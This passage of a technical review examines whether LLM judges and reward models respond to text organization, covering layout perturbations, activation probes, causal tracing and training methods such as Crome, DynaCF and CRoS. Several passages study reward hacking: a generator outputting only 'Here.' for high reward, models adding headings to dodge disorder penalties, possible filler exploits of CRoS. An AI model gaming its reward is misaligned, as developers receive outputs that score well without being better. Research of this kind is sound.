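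| FORTRESS | 83.3 | 72.5 | 82.5 | 80.0 |

Dev and colleagues report that formatting changes disrupt judges more than paraphrases do. That holds on average for essays and HarmBench, but paraphrasing did more damage on FORTRESS, with a match rate of 57.5%. The judges missed the expected grade on more than 60% of unedited essays, so most of their errors on essays had nothing to do with layout. The largest drop in the table is 18 points, for indentation on HarmBench, but it comes from so few texts that a few unusual ones could account for it.

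These results suggest that some judges' verdicts depend on layout features that should be irrelevant. The results don't show that these judges prefer the signs of organization, because an error counts the same whether the grade was too high or too low.

### Crossing order with headings

These experiments all change the visible signs and keep the order, while the shuffling experiments did the reverse. An experiment that changes both could measure how much each affects a judge's score relative to the other. It would start with well-ordered answers that have several sections and make four versions of each, in good or bad order and with or without headings. To create the bad order, it should move sentences only within their sections, so that every heading still describes the text below it.

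Here are invented organization scores out of 10 from three judges, each of which reads one version at a time.

| Version | Follows the order | Counts headings | Misses disorder under headings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good order, headings | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Good order, no headings | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Bad order, headings | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Bad order, no headings | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The top and bottom rows are the same for all three judges, so only the middle rows separate them. Write $s$ for a score, with G or B for good or bad order and H or N for headings or none. The effects of order and of headings are

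$$O = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{GH}-s_{BH})+(s_{GN}-s_{BN})\big], \qquad H = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{GH}-s_{GN})+(s_{BH}-s_{BN})\big],$$

and the interaction, which measures how far headings change the effect of order, is

$$I = (s_{GH}-s_{BH})-(s_{GN}-s_{BN}).$$

| Judge | Order, $O$ | Headings, $H$ | Interaction, $I$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the order | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Counts headings | 0 | 5 | 0 |
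| Misses disorder under headings | 2.5 | 2.5 | −3 |

A shuffle test on plain prose would not catch the judge that misses disorder under headings. This judge takes off 4 points for bad order in plain prose but only 1 in text with headings. If a developer used it as a reward, a model could avoid most of the penalty for disorder by adding headings to its answers.

People would have to score the same four versions, because a positive $H$ is a fault only if it is larger than the $H$ from people's scores. A negative interaction could also be correct, since headings may help readers most when a text is hard to follow. Measuring the interaction takes more data than measuring the other two effects. If the four scores have independent errors of the same size, the error in $I$ is twice the error in $O$, so measuring $I$ as precisely as $O$ takes four times as many texts.

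No published study appears to have run this experiment on reward models or LLM judges. The closest precedent, Lorch and Lorch's *Topic Structure Representation and Text Recall*, used human readers. It varied the order of a text's topics and whether the introduction stated the topics and their organization, then measured what students remembered.

For reward models, the nearest equivalent is RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style and content quality separately. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, each prompt has a better and a worse answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one gives nine comparisons. A reward model that relies on length or Markdown does well when the better answer is longer or has Markdown that the other lacks, and badly when the worse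 answer has that advantage.

The same approach would work for organization if the two answers differed in order instead of quality. The most informative pair would be a well-ordered answer without headings and a badly ordered one with headings. In the invented example, the judge that scores by order gives the well-ordered answer a 7 and the badly ordered one a 4. The judge that counts headings gives them a 3 and an 8, and the judge that fails to detect disorder when there are headings gives both a 7.

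## Do judges represent order internally even when their scores ignore it?

A judge that gives a well-ordered answer and a scrambled one the same score may not represent the difference internally, or it may represent the difference without using it in the score. In the second case, developers might only need to change how the model turns its internal state into a score, which is much easier than teaching it to follow the order of a text.

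Researchers can't look inside the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judges, whose scores barely changed when sentences were swapped, because those models are closed. The open models they have examined carry information about order. But in the largest of these studies, the main model's ratings also fell when the text was shuffled.

### What a probe can show

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the model. They train it using texts with known labels, such as "original" and "shuffled". If the probe labels new texts correctly, the activations contain information about the label.

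The model may not use that information. In a typical reward model, as Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe, the score is a weighted sum of the final layer's activations at the last token:

$$R = w \cdot h = \sum_i w_i h_i.$$

Suppose a reward model computes its score from two activations, one for content and one for order. A good answer gives (6, 2) and its scrambled version gives (6, −2). If the score weights are (1, 0), both answers score 6, but a probe that reads the second activation can tell them apart. A reward model based on Llama 3 8B computes its score from 4,096 activations, which can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

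Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that a probe can decode some information from a judge's activations, that editing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. Their experiments support the first two for human preferences in general but do not settle the third.

A probe's success may not show that the judge represents order. A flexible enough probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, which is why most researchers use simple linear probes. A probe can also rely on the same surface cues as a judge, such as an opening "Therefore".

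### CHORD and nine kinds of damage

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORD, a measure of how far a collection of texts differs from human writing. Each text goes into a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas". CHORD uses the 5,120 activations at the end of the prompt, from the third-to-last layer of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, rather than the word the model would produce. It doesn't train a probe on them.

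CHORD then compares the activations $g$ from the texts under test with the activations $r$ from a human reference collection:

$$D^2 = \overline{k(g,g')} + \overline{k(r,r')} - 2\,\overline{k(g,r)}, \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The bars denote averages over all pairs of texts, $k$ measures how similar two texts' activations are, and $\sigma$ is a typical distance between human texts. $D^2$ is close to zero if texts are as similar to those in the other collection as to those in their own.

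To test the measure, the researchers took 500 passages of 100 to 400 words from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit, and damaged them in nine ways. They used a language model to introduce contradictions, reversed causes, broken transitions and off-topic sentences. They used simple rules to reorder sentences, shuffle words within sentences, repeat sentences, and replace sentences with ones from a weaker model or from unrelated documents. As a control, they had the language model paraphrase up to three sentences per passage.

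The raw distances are hard to interpret, so the researchers standardized them. They repeatedly measured the distance between two random groups of undamaged human texts, which gave a mean $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The standardized response is $z = (s-\mu_0)/\sigma_0$, where $s$ is the distance for the damaged texts. CHORD counts as detecting a kind of damage only if its response to that damage is reliably larger than its response to the heaviest paraphrasing.

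The table gives the responses to the heaviest damage of each kind. The second measure uses the same type of distance with MiniLM, a small model that represents the general meaning of a text. The third is based on the text's predictability to GPT-2, a quantity closely related to surprisal.

| Change to the texts | CHORD | MiniLM | GPT-2 predictability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes reversed | 25.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
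| Contradictions | 84.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Broken transitions | 331 | 33.3 | 0.5 |
| Off-topic sentences | 79.7 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Sentences permuted | 358 | −0.3 | 7.4 |
| Words shuffled | 740 | 0.4 | 46.9 |
| Sentences repeated | 857 | 18.9 | 62.4 |
| Sentences from a weaker model | 1,150 | 69.5 | 62.4 |
| Sentences from other documents | 1,082 | 62.5 | 35.9 |
| Paraphrase (control) | 6.0 | −0.3 | 1.4 |

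CHORD detected all nine kinds. MiniLM was insensitive to sentence order and responded to permuted sentences as it did to paraphrases. Its ranking of eight text generators still correlated at 0.90 with people's ranking of them by how much sense their texts made (0.98 for CHORD). This is another case where agreement with human ratings doesn't require sensitivity to order.

The comparison between 358 and 6.0 is a little unfair, because the heaviest permutation reorders every sentence in a passage while the control changes at most three. The lightest permutation, which moves a tenth of the sentences, or two in a short passage, is a better match, and it still gave a response of 67.1. Gemma, Mistral and Llama models showed the same pattern as Qwen, with responses of 54 to 182 for permuted sentences and 3 to 7 for paraphrases.

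This is good evidence that the activations reflect sentence order. However, some of the response may come from pronouns and connectives stranded by the reordering, and the experiment had no control in which the new order was as good as the original.

### How much depends on the prompt

CHORD detected 38 of 40 combinations of damage type and severity when the prompt mentioned coherence, and 30 with a generic prompt. With no prompt, it detected 29 using the last token's activations and 26 using the average over all tokens. Asking about coherence evidently makes information about order easier to read from the activations. An ordinary reward model isn't asked about coherence, so its activations may separate ordered from disordered text less clearly.

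The same prompt failed with GPT-2. The largest version's activations revealed only 2 of the 40 kinds of damage, and in 27 cases they changed more with paraphrasing than with the damage. Averaging over all tokens raised the number detected to 18. But GPT-2's surprisal identifies shuffled articles very well, so a model can have information about order even if one set of activations doesn't show it.

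### The same model as a judge

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B as an explicit judge on the same texts. In one prompt, they asked it for a score from 0 to 10 for logical consistency, flow and overall quality. In the other, they asked it to rate coherence from 1 to 5, following G-Eval, an established method for LLM judges that averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one.

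Both judges detected all nine kinds of damage. Their responses to permuted sentences were 28.1 and 41.4, compared with 0.3 and 0.6 for paraphrases. So this model's scores depend on order, at least when the prompt is about coherence or flow.

CHORD uses a squared distance, while the judges' responses come from the difference between two average ratings. Squaring makes large standardized responses much larger, so CHORD's much larger responses, at 358 for permuted sentences, don't by themselves show the greater separation that the paper infers from them.

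A rough conversion shows how much this matters. Let $t$ be the difference between the average ratings, measured in standard errors. For two groups of undamaged texts, the size of $t$ has a mean of about 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, while $t^2$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The standardized responses are therefore

$$z_{\text{plain}} = \frac{|t|-0.80}{0.60}, \qquad z_{\text{squared}} = \frac{t^2-1}{1.41}.$$

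A plain response of 28.1 means $t$ is about 17.7, which gives a squared response of 222. The next table applies this conversion to sentence order, the four kinds of damage that a language model wrote, and the control.

| Change to the texts | CHORD | 0–10 judge | Squared | G-Eval | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences permuted | 358 | 28.1 | 222 | 41.4 | 468 |
| Broken transitions | 331 | 26.0 | 191 | 33.9 | 318 |
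| Contradictions | 84.3 | 16.2 | 78 | 9.9 | 32 |
| Off-topic sentences | 79.7 | 16.9 | 85 | 18.8 | 103 |
| Causes reversed | 25.6 | 9.5 | 29 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Paraphrase (control) | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

After conversion, CHORD's response to sentence order falls between the two judges' responses. The conversion is approximate because CHORD measures distance across thousands of dimensions, while a rating has only one. Still, most of the activations' apparent advantage seems to come from the choice of statistic. Qwen3.5-27B's activations show little sign of containing much information about sentence order that its ratings leave out.

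### Collections and single texts

CHORD compares whole collections, whereas a reward model scores one response at a time. An effect that is hard to see in single passages can be obvious across a collection. If shuffling lowered ratings by a fifth of a standard deviation, a shuffled passage would score below a randomly chosen original only about 56% of the time, but the averages of 500 shuffled and 500 original passages would differ by more than three standard errors.

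The effect on the judges' ratings was much larger than that. If each side had 500 passages, the 0–10 judge's drop of 17.7 standard errors equals about 1.1 standard deviations, and G-Eval's drop was about 1.6. If ratings were normally distributed, the 0–10 judge would score a shuffled passage below a random original nearly 80% of the time. These figures are for the heaviest shuffling, and smaller disruptions would be harder to spot. The results still suggest that a 2026 model can be considerably more sensitive to order than the 2024 judges were, although the studies also used different texts and prompts.

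### Contradictions in short stories

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) did find a gap between models' activations and their answers. It used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on human reading. The stories in each pair are identical except for a passage in the middle. In one version of the title story, Mary is a vegetarian, so it makes no sense when she later orders a cheeseburger.

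The researchers trained linear probes to tell the coherent stories from the incoherent ones, using activations at the end of either the critical sentence or the story. They also asked the models whether each story was coherent, using 30 variations of the prompt. The table gives each method's accuracy, where guessing would get 50%.

| Model | Probe at critical sentence | Probe at end of story | Model's own answers |
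| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 74% |

The models' ratings on a 7-point scale also differed little between the coherent and incoherent versions of the stories. Qwen2.5 7B gave them average ratings of 6.63 and 6.61, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, at 6.47 and 4.61. The last two models in the table reason before answering, but this didn't reliably help. Qwen3 8B sometimes found inconsistencies in harmless details.

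The first column makes the gap look larger than it is. That probe reads the activations at the critical sentence, which the researchers located in advance, whereas the model answers after the whole story and isn't told which sentence is critical. The probe at the end of the story is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy averages 70% across the six models, only slightly above the 67% for their own answers, and two models answered more accurately than the probe. With 50 stories, each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 10 points or more.

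Despite the drop between the two probes, the information may remain in the activations at the critical sentence, where later tokens can still retrieve it. De Langis and colleagues also point out that the probes may detect how unexpected the sentence is. Good stories often contain unexpected events, so a judge that lowered its score for every surprise would judge coherence poorly.

All of this concerns contradiction, in stories whose sentences are all in sensible places. A contradiction can be located at a single sentence, but a badly ordered report may have problems at many transitions, or a problem that is apparent only after reading the whole text. Probes applied at a single sentence might therefore be much worse at detecting disorder than contradiction.

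### Tracing how a rating forms

Causal tracing tests the second of Mukherjee and Sitaram's claims, that activations affect the verdict. Researchers run a judge on a clean text and a damaged version of it. They then run it on the damaged text again, but replace some of the activations with those from the clean run. If $X$ is the rating, the effect of the replacement is

$$\frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}.$$

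If the clean text scores 4, the damaged text scores 3 and the patched run scores 3.8, the effect is 0.8. Replacing those activations is enough to recover most of the lost rating.

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) applied this method to two open judges of summaries, Themis (not the code reward models of the same name) and a version of Prometheus. Both have 32 layers. GPT-4o made eight kinds of small edit, such as a misspelling or a swapped name. One kind, "sequential reordering", changes the order of words, clauses or sentences.

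In both judges, the first few layers detect an error at the word where it occurs. Around the middle of the network, attention, which moves information between positions in the text, carries the result to the end of the prompt. Later layers turn it into a rating, which becomes readable at about layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Reordering follows the same route as the other edits, but replacing attention outputs just after a reordered passage had little effect. Vasava and Jiang suggest that the judges compare more distant parts of the text for this kind of error.

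Llama 3 8B, the model from which Themis was trained, already has much of this mechanism. Its rating becomes readable two layers later than in Themis, and its early and late stages are less clearly divided. Training it as a judge seems to have sharpened this process rather than created it.

The study can't explain why judges miss disorder, because its tracing method only works when the rating changes. The method divides by the difference between the clean and damaged texts' ratings, so the effect is undefined when the ratings are equal. Vasava and Jiang therefore dropped every pair whose expected rating moved by less than 0.05 points. In the part of the study that traced individual words, only 25–40% of the readability edits, which include reordering, passed this filter. The rest, where the rating hardly moved, are the cases that matter for this question.

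It is also unclear how much of the reordering result concerns sentence order. The results were nearly the same when the researchers repeated the study on XSum, where each summary is a single sentence and reordering could only move words or clauses.

### Probes that agree with people better than verdicts do

*JudgeBreak* (2026) compares probes with judges on ordinary texts, in 95 test settings from creative writing to safety. Probes on Qwen3-32B picked the better of two texts 78.1% of the time on average. The best judge, whether a reward model or GPT-5.4 with a simple prompt, averaged 70.1%. The probes came first in only 43 settings, so their higher average must come from large wins in some of them. Choosing the best layer for each probe added 8 points on average, about as much as the probes' whole lead.

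For creative writing rated by experts, *JudgeBreak* found that probes were 96% accurate, while reward models were right only 11–15% of the time. Reversing the reward models' choices would make them right at least 85% of the time, so their scores must be using something related to quality, but in the wrong direction. However, the texts in each pair differ in content as well as structure, so the result doesn't show whether the reward models or the probes responded to organization.

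In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-27B, rate the coherence of summaries in SummEval. The judges' agreement with experts was 0.50 and 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Probes on the judges' activations reached 0.68 for both.

Part of that gain may come from learning how the experts use the scale. The probes trained on 1,280 expert ratings, while the judges saw none. The measure of agreement also penalizes a judge that ranks summaries correctly but rates them all a point too low. Summaries of the same articles, by the same systems, appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could have learned which systems write well. A probe, like a judge, can also agree fairly well with SummEval's coherence ratings without using order.

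The same problem limits what we can learn from probes of reward models. Huo and colleagues trained probes to predict human coherence labels from reward models' activations, but the labelled responses differ in content too.

### When reading the activations helps

Mukherjee and Sitaram offer a way to predict where probes will do better than verdicts. On LLMBar, a test in which the answer that looks better is usually the worse one, 50 judges' verdicts were right 46% of the time, while probes on the same judges were right 85% of the time. Much of the probes' accuracy came from length, since a rule based on length alone got 80%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still got 69%, compared with 51% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

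Across eight benchmarks, the probes gained most where length predicted the human label. On the three benchmarks where a length rule was right no more than about 52% of the time, they gained only 1 to 6 points over the raw verdicts. They gained almost nothing over verdicts averaged across both orders of the answers. Probes also gave no advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric.

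A length rule scores only 50% on a shuffle test. If the pattern held there, reading the activations would help little with order. That is only a guess, because the pattern comes from benchmarks where length was the main distraction. A judge could miss order for other reasons, and Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim that their predictor works in every setting. They did find that the middle layers of reward models can match human preferences better than the final score does, so the last step can evidently discard some useful information.

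### Why scores might miss order

CHORD shows that activations in recent open models distinguish ordered from shuffled text when the prompt mentions coherence. So a general inability to represent order probably doesn't explain why scores ignore it, at least in these models. A particular judge could still fail to represent order if its prompt or training never called for it.

Alternatively, the score may respond to order, but rounding hides the change. Haldar and colleagues computed each judge's probability-weighted average rating and rounded it to a whole number. A drop from 4.4 to 3.6 would disappear, because both round to 4. This may partly explain why G-Eval, which keeps the fractions, responded more strongly to permuted sentences than the 0–10 judge did, though the two prompts also differed.

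In a reward model, the information could reach the last layer and have almost no weight in the score. This is easy to test. Let $\bar h_{\text{good}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{bad}}$ be the average final activations for well-ordered texts and for badly ordered versions of the same texts. The average difference in score is exactly

$$w \cdot (\bar h_{\text{good}} - \bar h_{\text{bad}}).$$

If probes can separate the two groups but this product is close to zero, the model represents the difference but its score doesn't reflect it. If probes succeed at earlier layers but fail at the last one, the information is lost between them. The test would also need a control group of texts in an equally good order.

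No published study appears to have run this test on a reward model. The evidence shows that open language models can represent sentence order, and that one model's ratings also reflect it. It doesn't show that the judges whose scores ignored order represented it internally, or that a better final scoring step would have fixed them.

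## Can training make judges attend to organization?

DocReward, a reward model trained on documents with the same text but different layouts, learned to rank layouts roughly as people do. No published study appears to have done the same for the order of sentences or arguments. The most closely related work trains reward models to respond to quality and ignore surface features, and some of it could accidentally train them to ignore organization too.

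### Winners and ties

To train a reward model that gives the scrambled kettle answer a lower score but isn't affected by irrelevant changes, a developer would need two kinds of training pairs.

1. In the first, the original kettle answer beats the 3, 2, 1 version. This teaches sensitivity.
2. In the second, the two versions differ only in something that doesn't matter, such as whether the headings are bold or underlined, and the label is a tie. This teaches invariance.

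If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 if either version leads by 2 points. Training needs both ties and pairs with a winner, because a judge that gives every answer the same score satisfies all the ties, and a model trained only on pairs with a winner might learn to mark down any answer that opens with "Therefore".

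Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use both signals in a method called Crome. For each question in a preference dataset, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes that a good answer needs, such as accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites the preferred response to make one attribute worse, or the rejected response to make one better, and the better version counts as the winner. For the ties, the researchers pair two responses with an unrelated question. Neither response answers it, so neither should score higher, even if it is longer or more neatly formatted. They keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or scores with low confidence.

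Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from 79.1% to 85.5%. Accuracy rose most on safety, by almost 15 points, but fell by 1 point on ordinary chat. Training on tied pairs as well as pairs with a winner also made the models more robust than training only on pairs with a winner.

### Making scores steadier

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench items, including typos, extra quotation marks and paraphrases. None of these should affect which response is better. In the mathematics items, correct and incorrect solutions presented their final answers in different formats, and swapping the formats cut one leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

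Their remedy is to penalize the model for scoring a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ differently. If $s$ is the human score, the loss is

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 10. If the response scores 3 and its paraphrase 2.5, the second term adds 2.5 to the loss. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the 28 changes.

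| RewardBench category | Ordinary model, original items | Ordinary model, changed items | Regularized model, original items | Regularized model, changed items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The regularized model lost less accuracy than the ordinary model on the changed items in every category, even though it had trained only on paraphrases. Part of this improvement comes from starting lower, since it was 2 to 6 points less accurate on the original items. It was also less accurate than the ordinary model on the changed safety items.

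Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt this benchmark to test Crome, which did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. The changes reduced the accuracy of Crome's pairwise version by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. Crome's advantage over RRM therefore seems to come mostly from higher overall accuracy and only slightly from steadier verdicts.

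Using paraphrases as ties is risky when order matters, because a paraphrase can change the order. In an example from Wu and colleagues, "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin". That change is harmless, but if a paraphrase rearranged the steps for descaling a kettle, the penalty would train the model to ignore the rearrangement. A developer could avoid this by keeping only paraphrases that preserve the original sentence order.

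*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes how much the model learns from the existing pairs, without adding new ones. During training, simple rules edit the preferred response to remove surface features. For ordinary chat, the rules strip headings, bullets, numbering and bold type, shorten long answers, and replace confident or template-like phrases with neutral ones. The rules for mathematics and code are gentler and keep all the numbers.

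The method then checks how far the model's preference depended on what the rules removed. Let $m$ be the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, and $m'$ its lead after an edit. The margin change is $|m-m'|$, and a preference flip occurs if $m'$ is negative. The sensitivity score $s$ is the average margin change plus a penalty for flips, and the pair's weight in the loss is

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1-s).$$

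The researchers recompute the weights throughout training because the model's dependence on surface features changes as it learns. When they computed the weights only once, before training, the model did worse than one trained without weighting.

On RM-Bench, DynaCF raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.0% to 73.1% and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 72.2% to 74.2%. The gains were larger on the hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. The smaller model thus went from below chance to chance on these comparisons.

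### When removing formatting removes structure

DynaCF's rules treat headings and numbering as surface features, but both can help a reader. Suppose readers preferred the original kettle answer and rejected a version with the same six sentences in the same two paragraphs but no headings, because the headings show where to find the advice on prevention.

If the rule removes the heading text as well as the symbols that mark it, the edited response is identical to the rejected one. Its lead is then zero, so the margin change equals the original lead. If no other rule applies, the weight depends on how much the model has already learned.

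| Preferred response's lead | Margin change | Weight of the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 or more | 0.9 or more | 0.1 |

The better the model learns that these headings help, the less it learns from the pair. A developer wants that effect when a heading only looks tidy. The formula can't distinguish headings that help from headings that only look tidy, because it measures only whether the score depends on the heading, not whether it should.

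DynaCF can also reduce the weight of pairs that differ only in order, because it edits the preferred response but not the rejected one. Suppose both versions have headings, and the well-ordered one scores 0.3 points higher than the scrambled one. If the model adds 0.6 points for headings, removing them from the well-ordered version puts it 0.3 points behind. The margin changes by 0.6, so the pair's weight is at most 0.4, even though headings can't explain a preference between two texts that both have them.

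At least DynaCF never trains the model to score the stripped version as equal, and every pair keeps some weight. Labelling the two versions as a tie would do more damage. In the simplified model of a reward as a weighted sum, add a weight $w_f$ for visible formatting $f$ to the weight $w_o$ for organization $o$. If removing headings changes both, the tie pushes

$$w_f\,\Delta f + w_o\,\Delta o$$

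towards zero. Both weights may shrink. If other pairs keep $w_o$ at 1, and removing the headings lowers $f$ by 1 and $o$ by 0.4, the solution is $w_f = -0.4$. The model would then penalize headings by just enough to cancel the help they give. Adding pairs that reward good organization therefore doesn't repair a wrongly labelled tie.

Crome avoids part of this problem by choosing attributes separately for each question. The paper describes formatting in general as a spurious feature, but in one example a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and Gemini lists format as one of the five attributes. Gemini then creates a losing response by flattening the table into continuous text, keeping almost every word. This is close to an ideal training pair for organization, although the losing response also omits the requested table.

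Crome's ties may instead teach a model to ignore order. If the researchers attached the original and scrambled kettle answers to a question about income tax, the original would still be better ordered, but the label would be a tie. A model that gave every well-ordered text a bonus would have to stop doing so. It could learn to give the bonus only to relevant answers, but this is harder than ignoring order.

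None of the three papers appears to test whether its method preserves sensitivity to useful structure. RM-Bench can't reveal a loss of that sensitivity, because it treats formatting as irrelevant to which answer is better. reWordBench measures whether verdicts stay correct after changes that shouldn't matter, so a model that ignored organization completely could do well on it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may sometimes alter useful information.

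A safer training set would label each kind of change by its effect on readers. For the kettle answer, it could include these pairs.

| First version | Second version | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good order, with headings | Order 3, 2, 1, with headings | First wins |
| Headings in the right places | The same headings swapped | First wins |
| Headings in bold | Headings underlined | Tie |
| With headings | Without headings | Whatever readers of this text prefer |

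The last row is the difficult one, because it needs examples of both outcomes, which Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining against lists lacked.

### Rewarding reasoning that depends on its order

*CRoS* turns the effect of reordering into a reward. The method trains a model that writes solutions, not one that judges them. It splits each chain of thought into lines, treats each line as a step and shuffles the steps, keeping only orders that are far from the original. The measure of distance is Kendall's tau. For every pair of steps, the method checks whether the shuffled version keeps their original order. If $C$ pairs do, $D$ pairs don't, and there are $t$ steps, then

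$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{t(t-1)/2}.$$

Four steps make six pairs. In the order 2, 1, 3, 4, five pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. The order 3, 1, 4, 2 reverses three pairs (3 and 1, 3 and 2, 4 and 2), so $\tau = (3-3)/6 = 0$. CRoS accepts orders with $\tau$ up to 0.3, so it normally rejects the first order and accepts the second. Of the 24 possible orders, 15 meet this limit.

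An order with a low tau isn't necessarily bad. The order 3, 4, 1, 2 has a tau of −0.33, but it reads just as well as the original if steps 1 and 2 solve one part of a problem and steps 3 and 4 solve an independent part.

A frozen copy of the untrained model then measures how likely the original answer is after the ordered steps and after two shuffled versions. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the score is

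$$F = \ell(\text{original order}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(\text{shuffle 1}) + \ell(\text{shuffle 2})\big].$$

If the original has a log-probability of −0.1 and its two shuffles have −0.5 and −0.3, $F$ is 0.3. The method ranks the correct solutions to each problem by $F$ and gives higher-ranked ones more reward. Wrong solutions get none of this reward, so a model can't get it by reaching a wrong answer in an orderly way.

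The researchers used CRoS to train Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. It solved 46.8% of the 500 new problems, compared with 43.8% for the best alternative method, a difference of 15 problems, and 41.8% after training that rewarded only correct answers and format. When they sampled many solutions per problem, the average success rate was 45.8% with CRoS and 44.2% with the simpler reward, so the true advantage over the simpler reward is probably nearer 2 points than 5.

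The effect on faithfulness was larger. The researchers added hints to problems, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. With CRoS, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of these cases, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model and 18.8% with the simpler reward. But the model trained with CRoS followed misleading hints more often and refused fewer unanswerable questions.

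CRoS also shows why it helps to keep content fixed. Two rival rewards measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning by deleting steps from it. Models trained on them wrote chains of 316 to 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 for the simpler reward, and fewer than a third of those chains explicitly derived the answer. A third reward, based on inserted errors, made models check and correct their own work less. CRoS's chains stayed long, at 1,762 tokens, and 74% explicitly derived the answer.

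A model might still exploit CRoS by filling its steps with words like "this" and "the previous result", which would make the shuffled steps harder to follow without making the original reasoning any better organized. The researchers checked length, useful content and self-correction, but those checks wouldn't detect this.

A judge could also be trained on the shuffled chains, with the original as the winner in each pair. People or another model would first have to remove shuffles that still make sense. The judge would also need separate scores for correctness and organization.

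### Rewarding the structure of long texts

Attempts to reward order directly are older than today's LLM judges. Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, trained a small network to represent each recipe differently from the same recipe with its sentences reversed. The network ignored word order within sentences, so it could tell the two apart only by sentence order. A recipe generator then earned more reward the closer its text was to the real recipe and the further from the reversed one.

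The generator soon learned to get high rewards without writing a recipe. Given a title and ingredients for chili grits, it produced only "Here." Bosselut and colleagues fixed this by also training it to predict the words of real recipes. With that addition, rewarding the order of three to six neighbouring sentences improved most measures of overlap with real recipes, including the sequence of changes to the ingredients. Rewarding the order of the whole recipe made most of the measures worse. They also collected human judgements, and report that the order reward made recipes more coherent and less repetitive.

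Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Align to Structure*, train a small language model to write essays with two newer rewards. For the first, an LLM judge separately scores logical flow, hierarchical organization and balance, and the reward is the average. An essay scoring 4, 2 and 3 earns the same reward as one scoring 3 on each, so good flow can make up for a poor hierarchy. A judge that gives separate scores may still not assess each criterion separately, as Hu and colleagues found with GPT-3.5, although naming the criterion did help Themis, the code reward model trained that way.

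For the second reward, a program labels the relations between small units of text, such as cause or contrast, and counts the patterns they form. A classifier uses these counts and the essay's words to estimate the probability that a person wrote the essay, and that probability is the reward. This reward has two weaknesses as a measure of organization. Because the classifier uses the words, it may recognize human wording, much as DocReward may recognize human-made files. And because the program analyses long essays in separate chunks of about 400 to 512 tokens and combines the counts, rearranging whole chunks would leave the counts unchanged. Kim and colleagues report better essays and summaries of long documents than standard RLHF produced, but that doesn't show that the reward captures the order of an essay's main parts.

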